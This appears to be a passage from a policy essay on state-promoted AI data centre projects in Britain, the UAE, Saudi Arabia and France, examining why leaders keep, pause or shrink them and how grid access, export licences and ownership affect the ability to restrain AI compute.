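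The British Stargate project was also small compared with the American one. Loughton's planners allowed 50 megawatts for 23,040 chips, and at that ratio 31,000 chips would need about 67 megawatts. The American Stargate partners planned up to ten gigawatts, roughly 150 times as much. At Epoch AI's typical prices, the first 8,000 British chips and their buildings would have cost about $0.8 billion, slightly less than the Edinburgh supercomputer.

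OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and cutting its spending plans.

When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, nobody had applied for planning permission for more data centre capacity at Cobalt Park or started building it, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

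The "regulation" OpenAI complained about was mainly copyright. The government had intended to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work without permission, but musicians and other artists objected. In late March 2026, about two weeks before the pause, the government adopted an interim position that kept such works closed to AI training. OpenAI cited this mild restraint on use as a reason not to build.

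Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called that excuse "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright disputes. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT official, suspected that OpenAI also wanted to press ministers for clearer support. If he was right, a leader who promotes a private site gives the company some leverage, because it can threaten to embarrass the government by withdrawing and risks little if it has signed nothing. A government that owned the site would still have to worry about its own officials and suppliers, but a tenant could make that threat only if the site depended on that tenant.

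### A scaffolding yard in Essex

Nscale had firmer plans for its site at Loughton but a bigger problem, because Microsoft, the intended main tenant, pulled out. Ministers had promoted the site as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre, and Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale’s UK AI data centre project* calls it a highlight of Starmer's 2025 AI strategy. "Sovereign" here meant that a British developer would rent Nvidia's chips to another American company on British soil. Nscale planned to open the site in early 2027 with 50 megawatts of capacity, expandable to 90.

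In March 2026 the Guardian reported that Nscale's Loughton site was still being used as a scaffolding yard. In October Microsoft ended its agreement for the site. UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid, had told Nscale it couldn't supply enough electricity until the early to mid-2030s, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. Microsoft said the decision concerned "a single site" and that it would keep working with Nscale elsewhere. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power.

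Losing Microsoft is a serious setback because it was the only customer Nscale had announced for the site, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. Nscale was planning to sell shares in America at a $35 billion valuation. The table compares Loughton with the other two projects.

| | Edinburgh supercomputer | Stargate UK | Loughton |
|---|---|---|---|
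| **Owner** | The state | Companies | Nscale |
| **Who pulled back** | Labour ministers | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| **Stated reason** | No money set aside | Energy costs and regulation | No grid power until the 2030s |
| **Known cost of stopping** | A £31 million building | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| **Condition in autumn 2026** | Under construction | Paused | Looking for power |

Public ownership mainly affected who could restart a project. The Treasury revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with one line in a budget document. Starmer couldn't order OpenAI to rent chips it no longer wanted, and a minister who wanted to save the Loughton site would have to find both electricity and a tenant for it.

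The private projects also support the cheap-talk claim. A year after the announcements, neither site had delivered anything, and lasting political damage from either is hard to find. ITPro called Microsoft's exit "a potential embarrassment" for the government. By then Starmer had left office, so the minister who had to explain an empty site was usually not the one who had promoted it.

### How the totals were made

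In January 2025, Starmer's government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it offers data centres easier planning permission and better access to electricity. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from Parliament's research office, lists official totals of £28.2 billion in planned investment and 15,000 expected jobs across five zones.

The government said the North East zone, which includes Cobalt Park, would attract up to £20 billion. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, asked in a freedom of information request where that number came from. The science department answered that it had estimated the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. This account comes from the blogger europeanpowell, who advised on the group's report and strongly opposes the zones.

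If the grid can supply a site with 600 megawatts, using it all would require roughly £20 billion of buildings and chips, at Epoch AI's typical cost. That estimate can be sensible even if nobody intends to spend the money. If the £28.2 billion total includes it, most of the total is an estimate based on available power and may not reflect planned spending.

Some investors in the zone have made firmer promises. The science department's press release *North East AI drive to boost local skills and business growth opportunities* says that the data centre company QTS and its owner, Blackstone, have committed £10 billion. The word "additional" in the department's answer suggests that the £20 billion was meant to come on top of this. But ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government created the zone. Like Trump with Abilene, Starmer's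 ministers were partly claiming credit for work that others had begun.

The department acknowledged that its estimate of 5,000 jobs for the North East came from the developer, and that it had reused the figure for South Wales. It then scaled the figure down to 3,400 for a zone in Lanarkshire, Scotland. A minister later said that the North East data centres would create 1,600 direct jobs, 1,200 of them in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 per data centre.

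This could mean that ministers lose very little when a zone falls short, because the £20 billion was never promised and so cannot be withdrawn. They are in more danger from being found out, since voters react to the size of a figure once they have a benchmark for it. The origin of the £20 billion took 13 months to become public.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) is mainly about access to ministers. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental groups and two community groups, both after choosing those groups' areas as zones. The department's director of AI opportunities became chief strategy officer of Nscale's British arm in June 2025. Ministers who mostly meet people with money in a project will hear much more about what would be lost by stopping it than about any harm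 it might do. None of this proves that companies dictated the policy, and a government that wants private investment will talk to investors.

The zones also give local governments a reason to want construction finished, because councils can keep all the growth in business rates, the local tax on commercial property. In *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*, DSIT promises Lanarkshire a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years, paid for as data centre capacity comes online. Ministers probably designed the fund to win over residents, but it would also lead more people to object if a future government slowed the site, because local charities and coding clubs would lose money along with the developer.

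### Burnham declines to pause

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and had some room to change course. As mayor of Greater Manchester, he had argued for moving power from London to the regions. Computer Weekly's *SNP council backs datacentre halt and creates Burnham dilemma* asked in July how he would reconcile that position with a national policy of building data centres fast. Critics of the building programme included MPs from his own party.

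One of them was Ian Lavery, who represents Blyth and Ashington, in the North East zone. In September he asked Burnham to support a moratorium until regulation caught up. Burnham said that "at this point, I won't go as far as a moratorium" (James, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). He argued that a data centre could be a "magnet" for other investment, and reminded Lavery that councils in the zones keep the extra business rates.

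People were disputing the economic case that same week. Stan (2026), in *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*, describes a report in which Verdant predicted that new data centres would create only a quarter of the jobs that the industry body techUK had projected. On 17 September the government told the signatories of Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, "We will not pause data centre or BESS approvals" (BESS are large battery stores).

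Scotland, which controls its own planning system, went a little further. In September the Scottish Parliament rejected a Green motion for a moratorium after a minister warned that it would "send the wrong message" to investors. It then passed a Labour amendment saying that planners should make no decisions on data centres before new guidance arrived. LBC's *MSPs reject moratorium on data centres as minister vows new guidance* reports that the minister promised the guidance before Christmas and thought it "highly unlikely" that councils would decide any cases sooner. Parliament therefore accepted a short pause in practice, and Labour's Scottish members voted for something close to what their own prime minister had refused.

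### The Data Centre Covenant

Burnham's government offered conditions instead of a pause. In his budget on 28 October, the new chancellor, John Healey, announced a Data Centre Covenant. Operators would get priority grid connections in return for investing in local communities, creating jobs and protecting water supplies, according to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. Narayan, who had kept his job as AI minister, had promised a "distinctly Labour approach to British AI" that wouldn't just serve "foreign firms and foreign billionaires", according to TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*.

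A grid connection is about the most valuable thing the government can offer. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), an analysis for investors, notes that data centres account for around 73 gigawatts of the queue for connections. Britain's electricity demand peaked at about 45 gigawatts in 2025, and its existing data centres have around two gigawatts of capacity. Much of what is in the queue will never be built. The government wants six gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, so it plans to move projects it considers "strategic" to the front.

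A new Ministerial Control Centre, which Narayan's office will chair, would reserve grid capacity for these projects and give them capacity that others release. It might also transfer connection contracts from companies that already hold them. The government hasn't defined "strategic" or said whether the holders could refuse a transfer or whether it would pay them.

To qualify, a data centre must meet tests on energy costs, community investment, the environment, jobs and security. These tests are policy, not law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) describes the Covenant as consolidating and strengthening existing policy, and a lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* said most developers already worked along similar lines.

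Burnham's ministers could have made priority power conditional on a right to suspend dangerous training runs, but none of the five tests limits what anyone may train. The closest is the security test, under which the government expects operators to share information with it and take part in exercises for giving essential services priority in an emergency. Those exercises could help a government restrict other work on a site, if it ever needed to, without cutting off hospitals. But the same test encourages public services to rely on these sites, which would make a full shutdown harder.

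The Covenant also offers OpenAI nothing on copyright, at least in the law firms' summaries. The government tried to fix the power shortage but left the copyright dispute alone. Any leverage Stargate UK gave OpenAI doesn't seem to have been enough to win a concession on copyright.

The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed rules that would make it harder to hold back on building later. Developers of large projects would put up a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt until they connect to the grid, and would forfeit it if they gave up. For a 50-megawatt site like Loughton, the deposit would be about £12 million to £36 million. It is meant to discourage speculators, and probably would. But a company that stopped a project out of caution would also lose its deposit, and at the top of that range it would lose more than the £31 million the university had spent when ministers cancelled its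 computer.

The other proposal, a draft national policy for large data centres in England, includes a "presumption of consent". If some harm remains after a developer has tried to reduce it, planners would be unlikely to refuse permission except in exceptional circumstances, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). Consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027, so ministers could still soften it.

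### Did the successors find it easier?

Labour's cancellation in 2024 fits the earlier prediction that a successor loses less by reversing a project than the leader who announced it would. Reeves hadn't promised the Edinburgh machine, and she could blame her rivals for promising it without the money. Burnham's response in 2026 doesn't fit, because he refused to reverse a programme he had inherited from Starmer, who launched it.

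Burnham's case could be reconciled with the prediction by counting any successor who has praised a project as one of its announcers, but nearly every successor has praised something similar at some point, so this exception could explain away almost any counterexample. Burnham had done more than praise the project. As mayor he was leading a bid for a growth zone in the North West, according to europeanpowell's *THE DIGITAL ENCLOSURE*. He also came from Starmer's party and kept Starmer's AI minister.

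Money explains both decisions at least as well. Nobody claimed that the Edinburgh computer was dangerous, so the benefit of avoiding harm (H) in the earlier condition, H > M + (1 − e) × A, was about zero. The condition could then hold only if the right-hand side was negative, meaning that stopping had to win the government more credit for saving money than it lost for breaking the promise. It plausibly did, because the government could save £800 million and blame someone else. A moratorium on private data centres would have saved Burnham's Treasury almost nothing, deprived councils of business rates and annoyed investors.

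The two choices also differed in size, since Labour cancelled one computer and a research fund, whereas Lavery wanted Burnham to halt a whole industry. Deb Haaland has promised a similar pause in New Mexico, and she too would succeed a member of her own party, so sharing a party with the leader who announced the plans doesn't determine whether a successor keeps them. She faces a public that has turned against one enormous project. Burnham may not have felt the same pressure yet, and his phrase "at this point" left him free to change his mind later.

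Loughton would be a better test of whether Burnham feels bound by Starmer's announcements. It is a single site that Starmer's government promoted heavily, and it has no tenant and no prospect of full grid power this decade. Burnham could let it lapse and blame the grid, or his ministers could declare it strategic, move it up the grid queue and allow temporary generators on the site. Moving it up the queue would delay some other project that no prime minister had mentioned.

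## The Gulf: ruling families as owners and announcers

The prime minister who had promoted the Loughton site was out of office by the time Microsoft left it. Gulf rulers rarely leave office so soon. The ruling families of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia announce their countries' AI sites, control the companies that build them and expect to stay in power for decades. They can halt a project without asking a parliament or a planning court, but they would have to explain the decision themselves.

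### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025 Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus at the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres across ten square miles, and calls the campus the largest of its kind outside the United States. At full size it would use about a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

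The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle. Its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the 5 gigawatts reported in headlines, are due in 2026.

The Emirati technology group G42 is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy and MGX, a fund that was one of the first shareholders in the American Stargate. Whether G42 counts as state-owned or private makes little difference to stopping the campus, because one brother would have to persuade the other in both cases. A regulator would find it harder to restrict the site because its owner is also in charge of the policy.

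One of the builders, ALEC, is also state-owned, through the Dubai government's investment company, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. The American companies will presumably pay for much of the project over time by renting capacity, but the partners don't seem to have published how they split the initial cost.

Even the size of that bill is unclear, because sources give nearly the same price for the whole campus and for one part of it. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the campus would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Cabral uses the name Stargate UAE for the whole 5-gigawatt campus, but The Straits Times gives $30 billion for the 1-gigawatt cluster alone.

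The second version is much more plausible. At Epoch AI's typical prices, one complete gigawatt costs $44 billion, and the buildings, power and cooling for five gigawatts would cost about $70 billion, excluding chips. Thirty billion dollars might barely cover one gigawatt if construction is cheap or some of the hardware is on another party's balance sheet.

Cabral also mentions a spring 2025 forecast in the $20 billion range. If all these figures describe the same cluster, its price rose by about half in under a year without any visible argument over whether to continue. This is roughly what one would expect under a soft budget constraint, but a change in the design or in chip prices could also explain it.

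### What Washington can withhold

The UAE can't fill the campus without American permission. It tried to build its AI industry with both American and Chinese help until 2023, when the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the country because of its ties to Chinese technology firms. Joshi writes that the UAE then moved closer to Washington and aligned its security standards with American ones, though it kept several Chinese partnerships.

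The 2025 agreement went further. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, according to The Straits Times. The White House said at the time that the UAE would pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has put the country's total planned investment in America at $1.4 trillion over a decade. "We are not hedging," he said in a speech quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Joshi calls such spending a form of geopolitical insurance.

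From the start, the campus's computing power has been reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised to check who the customers are. These rules are mainly meant to keep the chips away from China, and they don't limit what an approved customer may train.

Export permits give Washington further leverage. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. At the power per chip planned for Loughton, 35,000 chips would need about 76 megawatts, which is less than half of the campus's first phase and about 1.5% of 5 gigawatts. American companies can bring in chips under their own permits, and later approvals may have raised the total, but the American government must approve nearly every large batch.

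American control is strongest before the chips ship. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived, and American officials can't easily get those back. But chips lose most of their value within a few years, so an owner who wants to stay competitive has to keep asking for permission to buy more. In this respect, Washington has more legal control over what G42 installs in Abu Dhabi than over what Oracle installs in Texas, because Oracle doesn't need an export licence to install chips in the United States.

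That control could be used for safety. A licence could require the operator to report very large training runs, or to suspend them if a test went badly, much as Belfield proposed for chip exports in general. So far the UAE's promises have mostly concerned China and security.

### Missiles and a quiet redesign

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March. In April Iran's armed forces published a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map purportedly showing its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran had already targeted.

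Construction continued during the regional conflict. Greg Jasmin, an executive at Khazna, G42's data centre company, said there had been no delivery delays, because Khazna had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on site, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

In September, however, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the larger plan. After the first phase, the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, with interceptors to protect them from drones and missiles. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish how close they were to a final plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that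 the project's details were under continuous review.

Both accounts could be true. The first phase does seem to be going ahead roughly as planned, and the capacity would still total 5 gigawatts if it were dispersed. But the UAE would give up the single giant campus and its claim to be the largest outside America. That could be a real loss of prestige, though nobody has to announce it while the total stays the same.

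Germany's reaction to Fukushima showed that an outside accident can help a leader who wants to change course, and foreign missiles are a very good excuse for doing so. A ruler who only wanted to avoid embarrassment could have announced the redesign and blamed Iran, so it is a little surprising that the UAE kept quiet.

Customers may be the reason for the secrecy. Jasmin said everybody had been concerned and wanted to know whether Khazna was still committed to building. Gulf states had sold themselves to investors as safe havens, and announcing a redesign would have meant admitting that one of their most valuable sites was in danger. There is also a military reason not to tell Iran where the next buildings will go. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence that the rulers feared losing face.

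The redesign is meant to make the sites harder to destroy, not to limit building. It could both help and hinder later restraint. Dispersal could make a quiet cut simpler, because dropping one planned site out of ten is easier than leaving half a famous campus empty. But air defences and tunnels add to what the owner has already spent. A data centre inside a mountain would also be harder to watch by satellite, so outsiders would find it harder to check whether the UAE was keeping a promise to stop.

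### Are the first 200 megawatts running?

The project's first 200-megawatt phase was probably not yet running as of early November 2026. ALEC reported in February that the structures were up, and in May Al Otaiba expected the phase "very soon". By August Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, was installing equipment and planned to hand over capacity by year-end. In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* called the phase nearly finished, and at the end of that month Zanon still described it as expected. Most of this comes from officials or companies with a stake in the project.

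On 2 November, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, watched OpenAI sign four agreements with local bodies, including the state oil company, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). One of them lets officials use AI to help check permit applications against the rules, starting with food imports. The computing already happens on chips in UAE data centres. Neither the ceremony nor the local computing shows that Stargate UAE is running, since Khazna has about 300 megawatts running elsewhere in the country, which is ample for a food import pilot.

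If the first phase opens by December, it will have met its deadline during a war, which few large construction projects manage. Leaders had plenty to announce before anyone confirmed that the first buildings were working. The campus had a presidential unveiling, a minister's speech and an ambassador's progress report, and OpenAI's new agreements brought another royal appearance.

### Humain's gigawatts

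Saudi Arabia has more companies involved, and how much they have built is less certain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the state AI company Humain, which he launched in May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

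The company has also raised its target for 2027 to 1.7 gigawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Progress on the ground looks much slower:

| Humain project | Planned size | Condition in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Oxagon campus, on the Red Sea** | 1.5 gigawatts | First 100 megawatts under construction, opening from late 2027 |
| **Al-Saad, in Riyadh** | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Looking for a builder |
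| **A third campus** | 6 gigawatts | A contractor is helping with early plans |
| **Expanded chip deal with Nvidia** | 84 megawatts | First 14 megawatts due by the end of 2026 |

MEED covers the first of these sites in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), the second in *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) and the third in *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). Humain's autumn announcements don't give the total capacity it already runs. The expanded Nvidia deal would supply about 5% of the 1.7 gigawatts. Humain has other suppliers and partners, but the 2027 target looks very optimistic because it would have to find most of the rest within about a year, and one of its 100-megawatt buildings doesn't have a builder yet.

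Humain's money still comes largely from the state. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owned the whole company until 1 November 2026, when the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49%. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that the government's National Infrastructure Fund has agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nearly $300 million of that will help buy chips for about 25 megawatts of capacity. Hardware for 25 megawatts costs about $750 million at the typical prices Epoch AI gives, so this part of the loan would cover about two-fifths of the cost.

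Humain now has two shareholders, PIF and Aramco, and a separate lender, but the state controls all three. It therefore lacks the independent funders who can end a bad project by refusing to put in more money. The crown prince chairs both Humain and PIF, and PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also chairs Aramco. If the crown prince wanted another billion for a troubled site, the request would go mostly to people who work for him.

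Outside customers could change this. Humain's chief executive wants to depend less on shareholders' money, and the company says it intends to find tenants before it builds. Nebius, a foreign cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, and an unnamed American client wants another 50 megawatts of Nvidia's newest chips. Keeping to that rule would stop Humain from building sites that nobody wants to rent, but once a tenant has signed a firm contract, stopping a project gets more expensive, as it would at Lake Mariner.

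### How The Line shrank

Oxagon is part of Neom, the $500 billion development in north-west Saudi Arabia that the crown prince announced in 2017. Heise's *Saudi Arabia significantly scales back Neom* calls Neom the kingdom's ultimate prestige project. Its best-known part was The Line, two parallel mirrored skyscrapers that would run for 170 kilometres. When the crown prince unveiled The Line in 2022, he said that more than a million people would live there by 2030 and nine million by 2045. If a public promise can commit a ruler to completing a project, this one should have committed him to completing The Line.

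By 2024 Saudi officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres of The Line by 2030, or 1.4% of its length, and to house fewer than 300,000 people there, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Dezeen's *Saudi Arabia lowers predicted number of residents at The Line by 2030*. The officials said their overall objectives were unchanged. Euronews (2026) reported in January that the crown prince now envisioned a much smaller Neom. The kingdom also indefinitely postponed the 2029 Asian Winter Games, which a ski resort at Neom was supposed to host.

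In April, Al-Rumayyan said that "no project in Neom has been cancelled", though he admitted that some had been postponed. He also said that finishing The Line by 2030 was "good to have" but not a "must have" (Khaleej Times, *Some Neom projects have been delayed, not cancelled, says Saudi PIF chief*, 2026). A month later, Neom was reported to have halted further work on The Line until at least after 2030. The finance minister has said that ego won't get in the way and that the kingdom will reverse announcements "without blinking" (Martin, *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*, 2026).

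Saudi Arabia has given less explanation for setbacks to other parts of Neom. All official references to a planned university were erased and its president was moved to another job, according to Times Higher Education's *Dream of Neom U dies amid doubts over desert megacity plans* (2026). Sources told Reuters that the kingdom is also quietly shelving a $2.5 billion Neom stadium for the 2034 World Cup, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026).

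The Line's full 170 kilometres remained an official ambition long after anyone was planning to build them soon, much as the Abu Dhabi campus has kept its 5-gigawatt figure through the redesign. But Saudi officials cut The Line because they were short of money, while the UAE seems to be changing its campus because of Iran. Nobody has reported that the UAE wants less computing power.

Money also explains why the man who launched The Line could shrink it himself, even though the earlier condition suggested that successors would find this easier. One estimate put the cost at more than $1 trillion, oil prices were low and the government was running deficits. As in Edinburgh, stopping saved far more money than it wasted. The cuts began about two years before the war, which later gave the government a further excuse.

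The ruler abandoned The Line, a prestige project, but AI was one of the things he spent the money on next, so the decision gives little reason to expect restraint on AI. Martin reports that PIF is moving spending towards infrastructure such as ports and data centres. In January the Financial Times reported that planners were considering turning The Line's site into a data centre hub cooled with seawater, according to TechRadar's *Saudi Arabia ditches its linear city dream*. Neom didn't directly deny it. The project that has actually started is the Oxagon campus, in a different part of Neom. Data centres have tenants and an income, so they may be harder to give up than a city nobody had moved into.

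### Who a ruler has to answer to

The Line is weak evidence that rulers without competitive elections lose nothing by reversing. The crown prince remained in charge and no minister visibly lost a job over it, but Saudi citizens can't vote him out and risk prison for criticising him. Their silence is therefore little guide to what they think, and he could have lost respect without it showing up in a poll or a newspaper.

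Under the theory of autocratic audience costs, relatives and other powerful insiders might punish the ruler. This is more plausible in some ruling families than in others. In 2017 Mohammed bin Salman detained dozens of princes, ministers and businessmen, which left few people in a position to discipline him. In Abu Dhabi, the president and his brothers share power more evenly. Even there, Sheikh Tahnoun, the brother with the most reason to be angry if the campus failed, is the one building it and would get much of the blame himself.

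Outsiders probably matter more, including the tenants who asked Khazna whether it was still building, the investors Humain hopes to attract, and the American government. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, told an American audience that the future of AI belonged to countries willing "to be held accountable". He was presumably inviting Washington to hold the UAE to its promises, and Washington can do so by delaying chip shipments.

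If it is mostly outsiders who punish rulers for cancelling projects, rulers should find it easier to cut projects that rely on domestic state money than ones with foreign partners. The Line fits this pattern, since the state was paying for nearly all of it. The sports venues fit less well. Saudi Arabia had promised a foreign organisation that it would host the Asian Winter Games and still postponed them, and the Neom stadium was part of its World Cup plan. But a sports federation has few ways to punish a government that pays for its tournaments. Nvidia, which supplies nearly all the world's best AI chips, and the US government, which licenses their export, have much more power.

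Gulf rulers seem to lose less at home than elected leaders do when they reverse course, but they could lose just as much abroad, at least when a foreign partner wants the project to continue. The partner might instead want it to stop. If Washington asked the UAE to pause dangerous training at Stargate UAE, the same dependence that usually pushes the rulers to keep building would push them to pause, because refusing would risk the next shipment.

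### Did Trump tie Washington's hands?

It is unclear whether Washington would ask. Trump stood next to the Emirati president at the campus's unveiling, so the announcement was partly his. The Commerce Department, which issues export licences, published the news with both presidents in the headline. An official there who wanted to refuse to license chips for the site would be obstructing a project the department had publicised.

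The loss of approval would probably be small, because few American voters are likely to feel strongly about a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and tighter exports could even look patriotic. Trump has threatened to tax data centres abroad. If he applied the tax to the Gulf, it would fall on companies involved in the campus he had helped to unveil. He may never impose it, but his part in the palace ceremony evidently didn't deter him from making the threat.

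The money at stake gives Washington a better reason to hesitate. Nvidia would lose sales, and OpenAI and Oracle would lose capacity they were counting on. If the White House's description of the deal is accurate, the UAE has to match its own data centres with ones in the United States, so blocking a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could also release the UAE from paying for an American gigawatt, an investment of about $44 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Gulf funds are also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An American company that depends on Emirati money has a strong reason to lobby for chip exports to the UAE.

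When Biden restricted exports to the UAE in 2023, he had no joint campus to protect and far fewer American plans to disrupt. A president taking office in 2029 would not have announced the deals but would inherit the contracts, the investments and perhaps several gigawatts of half-built sites. The comparison suggests that the deals limit Washington more than the announcement does, although one country and two presidents aren't enough to separate their effects.

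Washington's reason for suspending exports would also matter. If somebody in the UAE diverted chips to China, any US president could suspend exports and cite a broken promise. An alarming safety test result at OpenAI would be a much weaker reason to single out Abu Dhabi, because the company runs the same models in Texas. To stop a dangerous training run, Washington would have to restrict it in both places, and an export licence covers only the UAE.

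## France and the European Union: promoting AI sites while enforcing AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a wider reach than an American export licence because it covers every general-purpose AI model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. The politicians promoting Europe's computing sites also have power over this law. France votes on any change to it, and the European Commission, led by Ursula von der Leyen, proposes the changes and enforces the rules for the most powerful models. If announcing a site makes leaders less willing to limit its use, there should be some sign of it in Europe.

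### Macron's €109 billion

On 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump launched Stargate, President Emmanuel Macron told a summit in Paris that investors had confirmed €109 billion for AI in France. In his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he described the money as private investment, both foreign and French. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes him calling it France's equivalent of Stargate, at "the same ratio". It was worth about $112 billion, or 22% of Stargate's $500 billion. France has about a fifth of America's population, so the two sums were similar per person. Relative to each country's economy, the French sum was about twice as large.

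Most of the money was foreign. The biggest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, whose president had signed an agreement with Macron four days earlier. The agreement covered a campus of up to one gigawatt, costing €30 billion to €50 billion, which the French presidency said would be the largest in Europe dedicated to AI, according to Fortune (2025). The Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised €20 billion. A list by the Reuters journalist Gabriel Stargardter adds €10 billion from Fluidstack, the British cloud company that also rents Lake Mariner, and up to €6 billion from the American landlord Digital Realty. These four pledges make up 60% to 80% of the total, depending on how much the Emiratis spend.

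Governments were involved in some of the investment described as "private". MGX, which was to provide the first money for the campus, is an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the UAE president's brother. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, co-founded the campus with MGX, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral, according to École polytechnique. Some of the money also wasn't new, since Amazon had made its pledge at another of Macron's summits the previous May.

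### What became of the pledges

| Pledge of February 2025 | Promised | Condition when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| **UAE campus** | €30–50 billion | First phase of €7.5–8.5 billion near Paris, second site still to be chosen (June 2026) |
| **Brookfield** | €20 billion | Raised to €30 billion for sites at Cambrai and Escaudain (June 2026) |
| **Fluidstack, at Le Bosquel** | €10 billion, running by 2026 | Fluidstack withdrew, SoftBank took over the site (June 2026) |

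Fluidstack, which had signed only a memorandum of understanding with the government, withdrew. Mediacités' *Data centers* (2026) reports that Macron found a last-minute replacement, SoftBank head Masayoshi Son. Son promised €45 billion for three sites in northern France, including Le Bosquel, a village near Amiens. The parties put the deal together in barely two months, and the feasibility studies hadn't started when Macron announced it in June 2026.

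This looks like the kind of rescue the lock-in claim predicts. Le Bosquel got a richer backer, a bigger plan and a later deadline, 2031 instead of 2026. But it was also one of five places where the government expected to connect more than 700 megawatts within three to four years, so another developer might have wanted it without the president's help. The rescue also took Macron only a few conversations, whereas a prime minister with a state-owned site in the same condition would have had to find the money.

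Compared with the other pledges, SoftBank's is also smaller than it appears. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* gives the initial €45 billion as the cost of 3.1 gigawatts, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's typical prices, that pays for buildings, power and cooling but very few chips. The cloud company Nebius promised more than €8 billion for 240 megawatts, or about $39 billion per gigawatt, which must include most of the hardware. Governments add such pledges together for headline totals, even though some cover mainly buildings, power and cooling while others cover complete computing sites. SoftBank expects its investment to create 900 permanent jobs, about one for every €50 million.

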